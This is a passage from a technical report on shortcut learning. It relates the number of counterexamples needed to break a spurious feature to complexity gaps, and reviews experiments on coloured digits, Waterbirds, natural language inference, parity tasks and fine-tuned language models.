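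The conversion also shows that chance in the sampling of counterexamples could explain only a little of the gradual change. In the first row, it moves the crossover by only about 30 images in either direction. A much wider transition would have to come from networks that combine features or from differences between training runs.

### How independent the prediction is

The method measures complexity with the same kind of network whose behaviour it predicts. This isn't circular, because the learning curves come from networks that never see two informative features at once, but the shared network type does make the result less surprising. A network that needs thousands of images to learn shapes on their own will presumably also need many when colour is available, whether or not it compresses anything.

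A simpler rule would predict that a network uses whichever feature gives the lower loss on new images at that dataset size. The two-part code compares losses summed over all smaller sizes, so it predicts a later switch. If colour has a constant loss and the loss from shape falls in proportion to 1/√k, the summed losses are equal at four times the dataset size at which the current losses are equal. This factor is the same in every configuration, so both predictors would have exactly the same correlation with the observed switches, and only their distance from the diagonal could distinguish them. The reported closeness to the diagonal favours the summed losses, but Marty and colleagues don't test the simpler rule.

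The absolute number of bits is also uncertain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same area under the learning curve to estimate how much structure a model has absorbed, but describes the method as not rigorous. One reason is that the method subtracts one upper bound on a code length from another, and the result need not be a bound. On a mix of artificial and natural datasets, the area was typically several times larger than the length of an explicit code for a trained model, although the two correlated well. If the same is true of the digits, the networks' speed of learning determined when they switched, and the explicit code would have given too early a prediction for the switch.

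Marty and colleagues expect pretraining to lower the description length of the intended feature, because the network has already learned some of it. Halving C would halve the critical count. They trained all their networks from random weights, so they didn't test the effect of pretraining.

The experiments use small networks and 32×32 images because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch. The procedure also needs features that an experimenter can shuffle separately. Waterbirds would allow this because its birds and backgrounds come from different photographs, but CelebA would not, because shuffling gender among the portraits would change much else too.

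### Reliability and availability

In earlier experiments, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) directly varied a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Their paper, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguishes availability from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Each synthetic example mixes two hidden numbers, a core number and a shortcut number, into an input of 100 numbers. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matches it less often. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input, in some experiments by 64.

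When both features are imperfect, some reliance on the shortcut is optimal, so Hermann and colleagues subtracted the reliance of the best statistical classifier from that of the trained network. The difference was often positive. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut even though it was less reliable. This excess reliance was larger in deeper networks, and linear networks showed little of it. They also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. They derived that availability makes no difference in a linear network, but that a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, relies more on the more available of two equally reliable features.

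This makes it harder to predict the critical count from Δλ, because amplifying a feature doesn't change λ. The network can undo the amplification by shrinking the matching incoming weights, so each solution for the amplified data corresponds to one for the original data with the same geometry around it. Only the size of the weights differs, and that enters the crossover equation through the constant Δc. An experimenter who estimated λ perfectly would therefore still miss this kind of availability. A learning curve would probably show it, since networks tend to learn faint features more slowly.

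Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. An 18-layer image network favoured the circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if the circle's colour was less reliable. They also trained networks on 1,200 Waterbirds images in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on mismatched birds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or turning the background grey raised that accuracy, with the share of counterexamples held fixed. The number of counterexamples needed to break the background shortcut must therefore depend on details such as the size of the bird. They didn't vary the dataset size to find a crossover.

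### Related experiments from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment by Marty and colleagues, but *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) includes tests on coloured digits. Ordinary training reached 69% accuracy on data where the colour correlation had changed when it used 500 images, and 90% when it used 2,000. Networks given greyscale digits, which couldn't use colour, improved from 82% to 93%. About half of the gain with colour may therefore come from better digit recognition, and the other half from less reliance on colour. The improvement was smooth, as in the experiments of Marty and colleagues.

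The paper also derives a critical sample size for a linear model with several environments. This size is proportional to the number of parameters needed to specify the reliable input directions, divided by the number of environments and by the square of how much the shortcut's behaviour differs between them. This has the same form as C divided by the loss gap. But the paper doesn't measure the complexity of digits or colours, so it makes no numerical prediction to test on the coloured digits.

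A result outside images is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was to answer with the parity of the largest integer. They kept the dataset at 16,384 examples, varied the share of examples on which the shortcut was right, and counted how many of 30 networks at some point got all 2,048 new counterexamples right.

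| Counterexamples in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638 (10%) | 0% | 77% |
| 4,915 (30%) | 7% | 43% |
| 8,192 (50%) | 33% | 0% |

The one-layer networks learned the intended rule more often when there were more counterexamples, which is consistent with the critical count, but the two-layer networks learned it less often. When half the examples are counterexamples, the shortcut carries no information, so the intended rule saves one bit per example over the shortcut. Even so, none of the 30 networks learned the intended rule at that level.

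Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut helps because it is learned first. Once a network gets the ordinary examples right, those examples stop producing large gradients, and the counterexamples dominate the updates. When 10% of the examples were counterexamples, their gradient in the two-layer networks at the end of training was about 17 times as large as that from ordinary examples. This evidence is correlational, and the task may be unusual. When the shortcut is uninformative, knowing whether four of the five integers are odd or even reveals nothing about the sum, so a partial solution doesn't help, whereas even a rough idea of a digit's shape does.

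The experiment still shows a weakness in measuring features one at a time. To isolate the sum, Marty and colleagues would shuffle the shortcut, which produces the 50% condition. The two-layer networks failed in that condition, so the description length estimated from the learning curve would be enormous for the intended rule, and the formula would predict no switch at 16,384 examples. But when the shortcut was informative, 23 of the 30 networks learned the rule.

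## Language experiments that vary the number of counterexamples

Before Marty and colleagues predicted where networks would switch from colour to shape, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment on text in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They expected a network to need fewer counterexamples when the intended feature is easy to extract from the input relative to the shortcut. They measured each feature's difficulty by prequential coding, which involves training networks on growing blocks of data. They predicted which pairs of features would need more counterexamples, but not how many each pair would need.

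### Sequences of numbers

In their first experiment, the inputs are sequences of ten numbers and the shortcut feature is the presence of a 2. There are four intended features, each tested separately:

| Intended feature | Its description length (kilobits) | Shortcut's description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 176 | 0.42 |
| Has a repeated number anywhere, side by side | 242 | 0.37 |
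| First number equals last number | 398 | 0.37 |

Lovering and colleagues started with 200,000 training sequences. Half had both features and the label 1, and half had neither feature and the label 0. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the 200,000 with counterexamples, which contain a 2 but lack the intended feature and have the label 0.

With "contains a 1", the network (an LSTM, a small recurrent network) made no errors when counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data, or 200 examples. This was the lowest nonzero rate tested, so 20 might have been enough. With the harder features, the network kept relying on the 2 until counterexamples were a large part of the data, and with "first equals last" it failed even then.

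Description lengths in bits should fit directly into the crossover formula. A hedging shortcut loses nothing on sequences without a 2 and at most one bit on each sequence with a 2. We calculate that its total loss on 200,000 sequences is at most about 139,000 bits at any counterexample rate. The three harder features all need more extra bits than that, so the formula never predicts a switch.

That roughly matches the result for "first equals last", but the inputs to the formula are unreliable. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels uncoded takes 200 kilobits, and two of the features take more than that. A Bayesian learner could hardly do so badly, because its prior includes weights that guess at random. Lovering and colleagues explain that their networks overfitted the small early blocks and so did worse than guessing on the blocks that followed.

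The lengths also depend on how one measures them. For "first equals last", Lovering and colleagues got 398 kilobits from sequences that contain a 2 and 607 from sequences that don't. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) reported about 120 kilobits with a nearly identical network. It also found side-by-side repeats harder than "first equals last", the reverse of the order in the table.

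### Twenty pairs of grammatical features

In the second experiment, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned five networks to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, meaning that they trained each network further on a small labelled dataset. Four of the networks (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) had already learned from large collections of text. The fifth was an LSTM with ready-made GloVe word vectors.

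The intended feature was one of three rules of English grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb. The shortcut was an incidental property of the grammatical sentences in training, such as length, tense or an opening word like "often". If the shortcut was opening with "often", an ungrammatical sentence that began with "often" was a counterexample. Templates produced 20 pairs of intended feature and shortcut. With 2,000 training sentences, the tested rates correspond to 2, 20, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 counterexamples.

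For each pair, they recorded the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned network was almost perfect (an F-score, which combines false alarms and misses, above 0.99). They computed the rank correlation between this rate and several measures of difficulty. A rank correlation of −1 would mean the rate always falls as the measure rises.

| Network | Shortcut's length ÷ intended feature's length | Shortcut's length − intended feature's length | Shortcut's length alone | Intended feature's length alone |
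|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The thresholds fall in roughly the order that a complexity gap predicts. The harder the shortcut is compared with the intended feature, the fewer counterexamples it takes to break the shortcut. When the intended feature was easier, networks often learned it without any counterexamples. The crossover formula uses the difference between the two complexities. The difference did slightly better than the ratio for three networks and slightly worse for one, so the results are too close to decide between them.

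Much of the correlation comes from differences among the shortcuts, whose description lengths for BERT range from 12 to 3,421 bits, while those of the intended features range only from 93 to 443. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether networks give up a shortcut sooner when it is hard than of whether they adopt a rule sooner when it is easy. The way Lovering and colleagues measured the intended feature also makes some correlation likely. They trained a network to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, and a fine-tuned network must make the same distinction to give up the shortcut.

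Rank correlations depend only on order, so they would be the same if every description length were ten times larger. The tested rates are also far apart, so a pair that needs 21 counterexamples and a pair that needs 100 both get a threshold of 5%.

We can still put BERT's numbers into the formula. The agreement rule took 150 bits and the opening-word shortcut 12, which gives a critical count of about 19. A rule about missing objects ("I know what you recognized") took 443 bits and the length shortcut 28, which gives about 82. Both counts look reasonable. For GPT-2, however, the agreement rule took 629 bits and the opening-word shortcut 14, which gives 146. That is over seven times the count for BERT, even though Lovering and colleagues describe the two models' overall performance as on par.

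The overfitting problem also appears here. If the measurement used 2,000 sentences, uncoded labels would take 2,000 bits, fewer than BERT's 3,421 bits for one of the shortcuts. The first block was 0.1% of the data, which would be two sentences in a set of that size. These lengths may be good enough to rank the pairs, but I would not trust them to predict a count, even within a factor of several.

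### Counterexamples that lead to another shortcut

The formula compares two solutions, but a network may find a third. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, small numbers of counterexamples often seemed to lead the network to a third solution.

They used the number sequences described above but independently varied the number of two kinds of counterexample: sequences with a 2 but without the intended feature, labeled 0, and sequences with the intended feature but without a 2, labeled 1. They added as many as 100,000 of each kind to the 200,000 ordinary sequences and trained 1,191 networks in all. The test sequences used numbers that never appeared in training, so a network that had learned particular combinations of numbers would fail on them.

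With up to about 2,000 counterexamples of the second kind (1% of the data), accuracy rose on new sequences of that kind, but accuracy on sequences with neither feature often fell and otherwise stayed flat. All the accuracies rose together only beyond that number. Jha and colleagues describe the first phase as consistent with a switch from "no 2 means 0" to "no 2 means 1".

The network can't have followed that second rule on its training data, though, because it would have got about 100,000 sequences wrong to get 2,000 right. More likely, it learned something about the training numbers that didn't hold for new ones. Jha and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a similar dip elsewhere in their results. They think that at around 1%, the network has too little data to learn the intended feature and uses others that work in training but fail on new data, such as particular pairs of neighbouring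 numbers.

In terms of free energy, this would be an intermediate solution with its own critical count. Take the earlier figures, with 10,000 examples, an intended solution whose λ is 20 higher than the shortcut's, and a loss of 2 nats per counterexample for the shortcut. Without a third solution, the switch comes at 92 counterexamples. Now add an intermediate solution whose λ is only 5 higher than the shortcut's and which loses 1 nat per counterexample. It overtakes the shortcut at

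5 × 9.2 / (2 − 1) = 46 counterexamples

and the intended solution overtakes it at

15 × 9.2 / 1 = 138 counterexamples.

Between 46 and 138 counterexamples, the posterior favours an intermediate solution over both the original shortcut and the intended solution. This raises the number of counterexamples needed for the intended solution from 92 to 138. If the intermediate solution needed 15 of the 20 extra units of λ instead of 5, the posterior would never favour it, and would switch directly from the shortcut to the intended solution at 92. Whether a small number of counterexamples leads to a new shortcut therefore depends on whether a solution with little added complexity explains a good part of them.

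Using only one kind of counterexample causes a different problem. If every counterexample has a 2 but lacks the intended feature, the rule "label 1 if the sequence has both a 2 and the intended feature" fits all the training data, just as the intended rule does. The loss gap between the two rules is zero, so adding more counterexamples of this kind can't favor one over the other. This would explain a result for side-by-side repeats. When the training data had at most 10 counterexamples of the second kind, which have the intended feature but no 2, the number of the first kind made no difference to the network's accuracy on the second.

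Lovering and colleagues used only the first kind, and their LSTM showed the same gap. It learned to recognise the harder features in sequences that contained a 2, but not in sequences without one. Practitioners usually have only one kind of counterexample too, because it is much easier to produce than the other.

Jha and colleagues started every training set from 200,000 sequences. They note that they can't tell, as a result, whether the turning point is about 2,000 counterexamples or about 1% of the data.

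### Word overlap in inference tasks

In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The usual training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 pairs. When the first sentence contains every word of the second, the answer is usually yes, so word overlap is a good shortcut. It fails on the pair "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer". HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built in 2019, consists of high-overlap pairs, and in half of them the second sentence does not follow from the first.

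Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, added 101, 405 or 1,215 counterexamples to MNLI, generated automatically by swapping the subject and object of a sentence, and then fine-tuned BERT. The rows below show BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs where overlap points to the wrong answer, except the last row, which shows its accuracy on pairs where overlap points to the right answer.

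| Type of HANS pair | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Relative clauses | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Passives | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Second sentence is a continuous piece of the first | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| All overlap pairs where overlap is right | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

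For swapped sentences, about 0.1% of the training data was enough. The values are averages over 15 training runs for each set size (100 runs with none added), and the set sizes are far apart, so the table can't show how sharp the switch was. Min and colleagues suggest sampling the sizes more densely.

The counterexamples also helped with prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which they weren't designed to cover. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented much of the relevant syntax and only needed training examples that required using it. In this report's terms, that means the complexity gap was small for those constructions.

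On passives, however, adding 405 pairs raised accuracy from 0.01 to 0.29 where overlap is wrong but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.67 where overlap is right. The sum of the two accuracies, which would be 1 for a network that ignored the difference between these cases, went from 1.01 to 0.96, so BERT had only become more inclined to answer "no". On relative clauses, adding 1,215 pairs raised the sum from 1.32 to 1.72, so BERT had learned to tell the cases apart. The same training set thus led the network to the intended solution for some constructions and to a new bias for others.

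One of Min and colleagues' less successful methods may also show the dip that Jha and colleagues found. The method kept the original first sentence of an MNLI pair and swapped subject and object only in the second. Accuracy on overlap pairs fell from 0.28 to 0.07 with 101 such counterexamples, then rose to 0.40 and 0.44 with the larger sets. Min and colleagues ran this method only five times per size, so the dip could be chance.

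### Counterexamples already in the data

MNLI already contains counterexamples to the overlap shortcut before any are added. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) counted 727 pairs with complete word overlap where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. According to McCoy and colleagues, the shortcut is wrong for about a tenth of overlapping pairs. If the 727 are also a tenth of the pairs with complete overlap, a hedging overlap rule loses about 2,400 nats on them. By the crossover formula, that loss outweighs a complexity gap of about 180.

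Yet BERT mostly kept the shortcut until Min and colleagues added a few hundred swapped sentences. The real gap may have been larger than 180, or BERT may have memorised the exceptions. I think it is at least as likely that the 727 pairs don't all favour the same rule. Some may be solvable by spotting a negation in the first sentence, which a network can learn to do without learning who did what to whom. In that case, fewer than 727 pairs are evidence for syntax, whereas all 405 swapped sentences bear on word order.

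Tu and colleagues also removed counterexamples. They sorted the pairs with a negative answer by overlap and deleted those with the most overlap first. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained networks were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs made little difference. The deletions went far beyond the 727 pairs with complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap may also have acted as counterexamples. When a shortcut feature varies by degree, there is no single number m to put in the formula.

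They compared this with a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Its training set of 364,000 pairs includes 247 in which the questions contain the same words but differ in meaning. Pretraining helped much less on this task. BERT scored 36% on PAWS, a test set of such pairs, compared with 62.5% on HANS.

To find out why, Tu and colleagues trained networks directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set. The networks quickly reached 100% on HANS but were slow to reach about 90% on PAWS. A slower learning curve means a longer description, so the theory predicts a higher critical count for PAWS. The results fit this prediction, but the original training set for PAWS also had only a third as many counterexamples as the one for HANS, which alone would have lowered the PAWS score.

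### Training time and weight decay

BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues trained for 20 passes, while Min and colleagues stopped after three. The number of counterexamples predicted from free energy depends only on the dataset and the network, but the number measured in an experiment also depends on when training stops. Stopping after three passes may well have made the shortcut look harder to break than it is.

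The critical count should also depend on weight decay, the penalty on large weights, and rise as that penalty gets stronger. A shortcut that gets its counterexamples wrong is penalized mostly through the loss, which weight decay doesn't change, while the intended solution is penalized for its larger weights. Weight decay barely affected the switch that Varma and colleagues measured, but in that case both solutions fit the training data.

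In Chou and Hoang's runs with 10% counterexamples and weight decay four times stronger than in their main runs, 21 of 30 two-layer networks learned the parity rule perfectly at some point. But 15 of the 21 later fell back to nearly the performance of the shortcut. With this much weight decay, 1,638 counterexamples were apparently enough for a network to find the intended solution but usually not enough to keep it there.

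The results from one of their tasks with three possible labels are harder to explain. The label was the remainder when the sum was divided by three, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. A shortcut that is right a third of the time therefore carries no information. None of the two-layer, two-head networks learned the rule with such a shortcut, but 90% did when the shortcut was right half the time, and 93% did when it was right only 15% of the time. As in the parity task, these networks did worst with an uninformative shortcut, even though the formula gives the intended rule its largest advantage there.

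### Pretraining and the complexity gap

If pretraining makes the intended feature easier to extract, it should lower the critical count. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature competed with a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Each task's training set had 10,000 sentences, and 0, 10, 30 or 100 of them were counterexamples.

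At every level of pretraining except the lowest, they found a point at which the grammatical feature began to win. We can use these points to infer the size of the complexity term (Δλ log n + Δc) that a hedging shortcut's loss would have to match.

| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples at the switch | Implied complexity term (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 | more than 560 |
| 10 million and 100 million | 30 to 100 | 200 to 560 |
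| 1 billion | 10 to 30 | 80 to 200 |
| About 30 billion | around 0 | around 0 |

A term of 200 nats corresponds to a Δλ of about 22 if the constants cancel. λ is a property of a solution and doesn't depend on where training starts. Pretraining changes which solutions lie near the starting weights, and this probably affects the term mainly through the constant.

The complexity values in the table are inferred from the switch, so they don't test the formula. The table also averages over tasks that differed greatly. When the shortcut was capitalisation and the intended feature was an irregular past tense, the public RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples, while the versions trained on 100 million and 1 billion words both needed 100. When the shortcut was sentence length, most networks followed the grammatical feature without any counterexamples.

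### Feature strength and recent language models

Experiments from 2026 tested many more pairs of features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Researchers fine-tuned the model to sort passages into two classes that differed in two features, for example Spanish code and English prose. They then gave it Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it had learned. They could build 663 pairs from 37 features.

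They found that one number per feature, its strength, predicts most of the results. The stronger feature wins, and the difference in strength predicts by how much. When they left a pair of features out of the fit, the strengths still predicted the winner 92% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies is therefore at particular risk of learning something else.

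They also added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature, and found that the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their fraction of the data. The crossover formula predicts this when the intended feature is reliable and the shortcut has no advantage on ordinary examples. Both conditions probably held here, because one language model wrote passages with specified features and another checked that each passage had them.

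In another test, they trained on three of the four combinations and held out the fourth. The model got the fourth right for 69% of the pairs and failed systematically when the difference in strength was above about 12.7 nats. As with one-sided counterexamples, a rule that requires both features fits the three combinations as well as the intended rule does, so the training loss can't rule it out.

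Strengths describe how confidently a trained classifier follows one feature over another on new passages. They are in nats, but they aren't free energies. To turn them into critical counts, someone would have to measure how the number of counterexamples needed grows with the difference in strength.

Shortcuts also appear in full-scale training of chat models. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. In about 250 of its 940,000 fine-tuning prompts, the user asks when somebody invented something they didn't invent, and the correct response is to reject the premise. The model learned to reject true premises as well, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

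Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these prompts and of counterexamples, which were correctly answered questions about real inventors. Either removing the original prompts or adding counterexamples reduced the false denials. They plot the results but do not estimate a threshold.

The shortcut applies to only 250 prompts to begin with, far fewer than the 940,000 examples in the dataset. This matters because a hedging shortcut is less wrong about each counterexample when counterexamples are common among the prompts it applies to. With a complexity gap of 20, we get a critical count of about 160. If all 940,000 examples supported the shortcut, it would be about 24.

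Even 250 may be the wrong number to use, because these prompts belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users. When Murray and colleagues left out the rest of that set, the model rejected fewer true premises. The other prompts had evidently strengthened the shortcut too, although they don't share its question format.

Other work on chat models has tested too few data mixes to locate a switch. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares three fine-tuning methods on Llama models, but only with a spurious feature in 10% or 90% of the data. On one instruction-following task, average accuracy with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, was 0.40 at 10% and 0.37 at 90%. All three models did slightly worse at 90%, as expected, but a threshold could lie between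 the two percentages or outside them.

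## Worst-group accuracy as the minority group grows

Researchers who train image models have varied the number of counterexamples more often than those who train chat models, usually to compare methods for removing shortcuts. They include ordinary training as a baseline, which gives several curves of accuracy against the number of counterexamples.

Most of this work uses Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is the collection of sentence pairs from the word-overlap experiments, but here the shortcut is that a word such as "no" or "never" in the second sentence usually goes with a contradiction. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the group sizes. The two accuracy columns come from Sagawa and colleagues and from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022).

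| Dataset | Training examples | Minority examples | Worst-group accuracy (Sagawa) | Worst-group accuracy (Kirichenko) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water | 60.0% | 74.9% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 41.1% | 46.9% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed and 1,992 neutral pairs with a negation | 65.7% | 65.9% |

Across these rows, worst-group accuracy doesn't consistently rise with the number of minority examples. CelebA has almost six times as many as Waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy is lower. Training settings also matter a great deal. With the same 240 counterexamples in Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got worst-group accuracies from 24.1% to 76.5% by changing the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image augmentation, and Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% by stopping after one pass through the data.

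In two of the three datasets, the shortcut can't do the task on its own. Only 24% of the women in CelebA's training set are blond, so a rule using only gender would predict dark hair for everybody and be right 85% of the time. The trained networks are right about 95% of the time, so they must be using hair. Gender presumably changes how much evidence of blond hair it takes for them to predict it. In MultiNLI, only 7% of the pairs contain a negation. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on MultiNLI without the minority groups, its worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, practically the same as with those groups included. So the curve for the negation shortcut is flat from zero to about 3,500 counterexamples.

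### Measured curves

Waterbirds and coloured digits are closer to the two-solution picture. Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They took a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it separately on each version. They also trained a small network from scratch on digits sorted into five classes, each with its own usual colour.

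In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) trained on ten digit classes with 0.5% to 5% counterexamples. *CosFairNet* (2024) gives the exact counts for these shares. Lee and colleagues report accuracy on test images whose colour is unrelated to the digit, so about a tenth of the images have the expected colour by chance. The table estimates accuracy on the mismatched images by assuming the network gets all the matching ones right and subtracting them.

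| Dataset | Training examples | Counterexamples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 4,555 | 0 | 38.4% |
| | 4,795 | 240 | 73.8% |
| | 4,795 | about 2,400 | 91.9% |
| Five-class digits (worst group) | 54,000 | 0 | 0.0% |
| | 54,000 | 270 | 0.0% |
| | 54,000 | 2,700 | 40.8% |
| | 54,000 | 5,400 | 66.0% |
| | 54,000 | 10,800 | 85.1% |
| | 54,000 | 43,200 (colour uninformative) | 94.5% |
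| Ten-class digits (all mismatched images) | 55,000 | 249 | 27% |
| | 55,000 | 491 | 46% |
| | 55,000 | 986 | 62% |
| | 55,000 | 2,449 | 81% |

The subtraction seems to work. *SelecMix* (2022) directly measured accuracy on mismatched ten-class digits and found 44.1% at a 1% minority share and 59.3% at 2%, both within three points of the estimates.

All three curves rise smoothly. On the ten-class digits, each doubling of the counterexamples adds about 14 to 19 points, with no sign of a jump between 249 and 2,449. For a Bayesian learner, the derivation predicted a step only a few counterexamples wide, or a few dozen with sampling noise. Lee and colleagues also trained networks to tell young faces from old ones, with gender as the shortcut. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.0%, 69.0% and 82.9% as the share of counterexamples grew from 0.5% to 1%, 2% and 5%. *Avoiding spurious correlations via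 logit correction* (2022) reports that accuracy also rises with the share of counterexamples on coloured digits and on small photographs with artificial corruptions.

With 2,700 counterexamples, the five-class networks had a mean accuracy of 41% and a standard deviation of 3.6 points over three runs, so each network was partway up the curve. Averaging networks that had switched with networks that hadn't could also make a step look like a slope, but each network would then score near 0% or near 94%, and the standard deviation would be more than 40 points.

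The two curves for digits differ widely at similar counts. With about 250 counterexamples, accuracy is 0% on one and 27% on the other, and with about 2,500 it is roughly 40% and 81%. Differences in training and scoring may explain much of this gap. Kirichenko and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of 25 groups after five passes through the data, while Lee and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps and recorded the best average accuracy over all test images during training.

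### Why the curves are smooth

A smooth rise might have nothing to do with shortcuts. With few examples of a group, a network estimates whatever is particular to that group poorly, and with more examples it does better. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a group's loss as

loss ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. The first term falls as the group itself grows, the second falls as the whole dataset grows, and δ is the loss that remains with unlimited data. (This δ is unrelated to the extra loss on a counterexample.)

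One of their tasks was to tell whether the thing in a picture travels by air or by land. The groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). Both labels were equally common in both groups, so knowing the group didn't help predict the label, and there was no shortcut to break. The curve was still smooth. In their fit, the error on animals fell from about 19% with 500 animal pictures to about 7% with 5,000. The exponent p was 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles. The total size of the dataset hardly mattered.

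Other tasks gave different patterns. In predicting book ratings from reviews, where the groups were genres, the total number of reviews mattered much more than the number from the same genre. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading too much into individual parameters, since quite different values can fit the same data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that some groups gain little or nothing from a larger share of the training data, and proposes that the gain depends on how far apart the groups lie in the network's internal representation.

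On the ten-class digits, the error on mismatched images falls with an exponent of about 0.43 between the first two points, then 0.51, then 0.76. The early part of the curve resembles the results for the animals and vehicles, but a single power law doesn't fit the whole curve.

On Waterbirds, estimation error in the bird feature explains little of the shortfall. If too few examples had left the network poor at recognising birds in unusual places, it would also have done badly when the background was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, and the network trained with 240 counterexamples had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 94.7% for the network trained on balanced data. The network trained without counterexamples reached 94%.

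Another possibility is that the shortcut consists of many shortcuts, each with its own sharp threshold. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained from different random weights used different parts of a face to detect gender, such as the lips or the hair. In the coloured digits, "red means 0" and "green means 1" are separate rules, and a network could drop one before the other. But to explain the ten-class curve, the thresholds would have to range from below 249 to above 2,449 counterexamples. The complexity gaps would then have to differ by a factor of at least seven, which seems large for ten digits. Plotting a separate curve for each digit would show whether this explanation is right, because each curve should then look like a step.

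The remaining explanation is that the network adds up the evidence from both features. Kirichenko and colleagues found direct evidence of this on Waterbirds by giving a trained network the bird alone, the background alone and the complete image. The network's score for the complete image was close to the sum of the other two, so it processed the two features almost independently and combined them at the end.

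Blending can produce a smooth curve even if there is no complexity gap at all. Suppose the evidence from the intended feature follows two equally wide bell curves, one for each label, with centres D standard deviations apart. By itself, this feature is right with probability Φ(D/2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If the shortcut feature contributes b nats of evidence for the wrong label, the best combined rule is right with probability

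Φ(D/2 − b/D)

On balanced Waterbirds data the accuracy is 91.9%, so D is 2.8. When 5% of the backgrounds are mismatched, the background provides log 19, or 2.9 nats, of evidence about the label. An ideal statistician who used both features would therefore classify only 64% of the mismatched images correctly. The measured worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, so the network relied on the background somewhat less than the ideal statistician would.

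For the five-class digits, the same calculation reduces each image to a choice between two classes, the true one and the one that the colour indicates. This approximation is rough but still allows a useful comparison.

| Counterexamples (of 54,000) | Ideal blend | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10,800 | 77% | 85.1% |
| 5,400 | 68% | 66.0% |
| 2,700 | 60% | 40.8% |
| 270 | 31% | 0.0% |

When counterexamples are fairly common, the blend roughly matches the measurements. When they are rare, the network relies on colour much more than the ideal statistician would. Hermann and colleagues found a similar over-reliance on features that are easy to extract. The excess here could come from a complexity gap or from stopping training after five passes through the data.

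### Inferring a complexity gap from a curve

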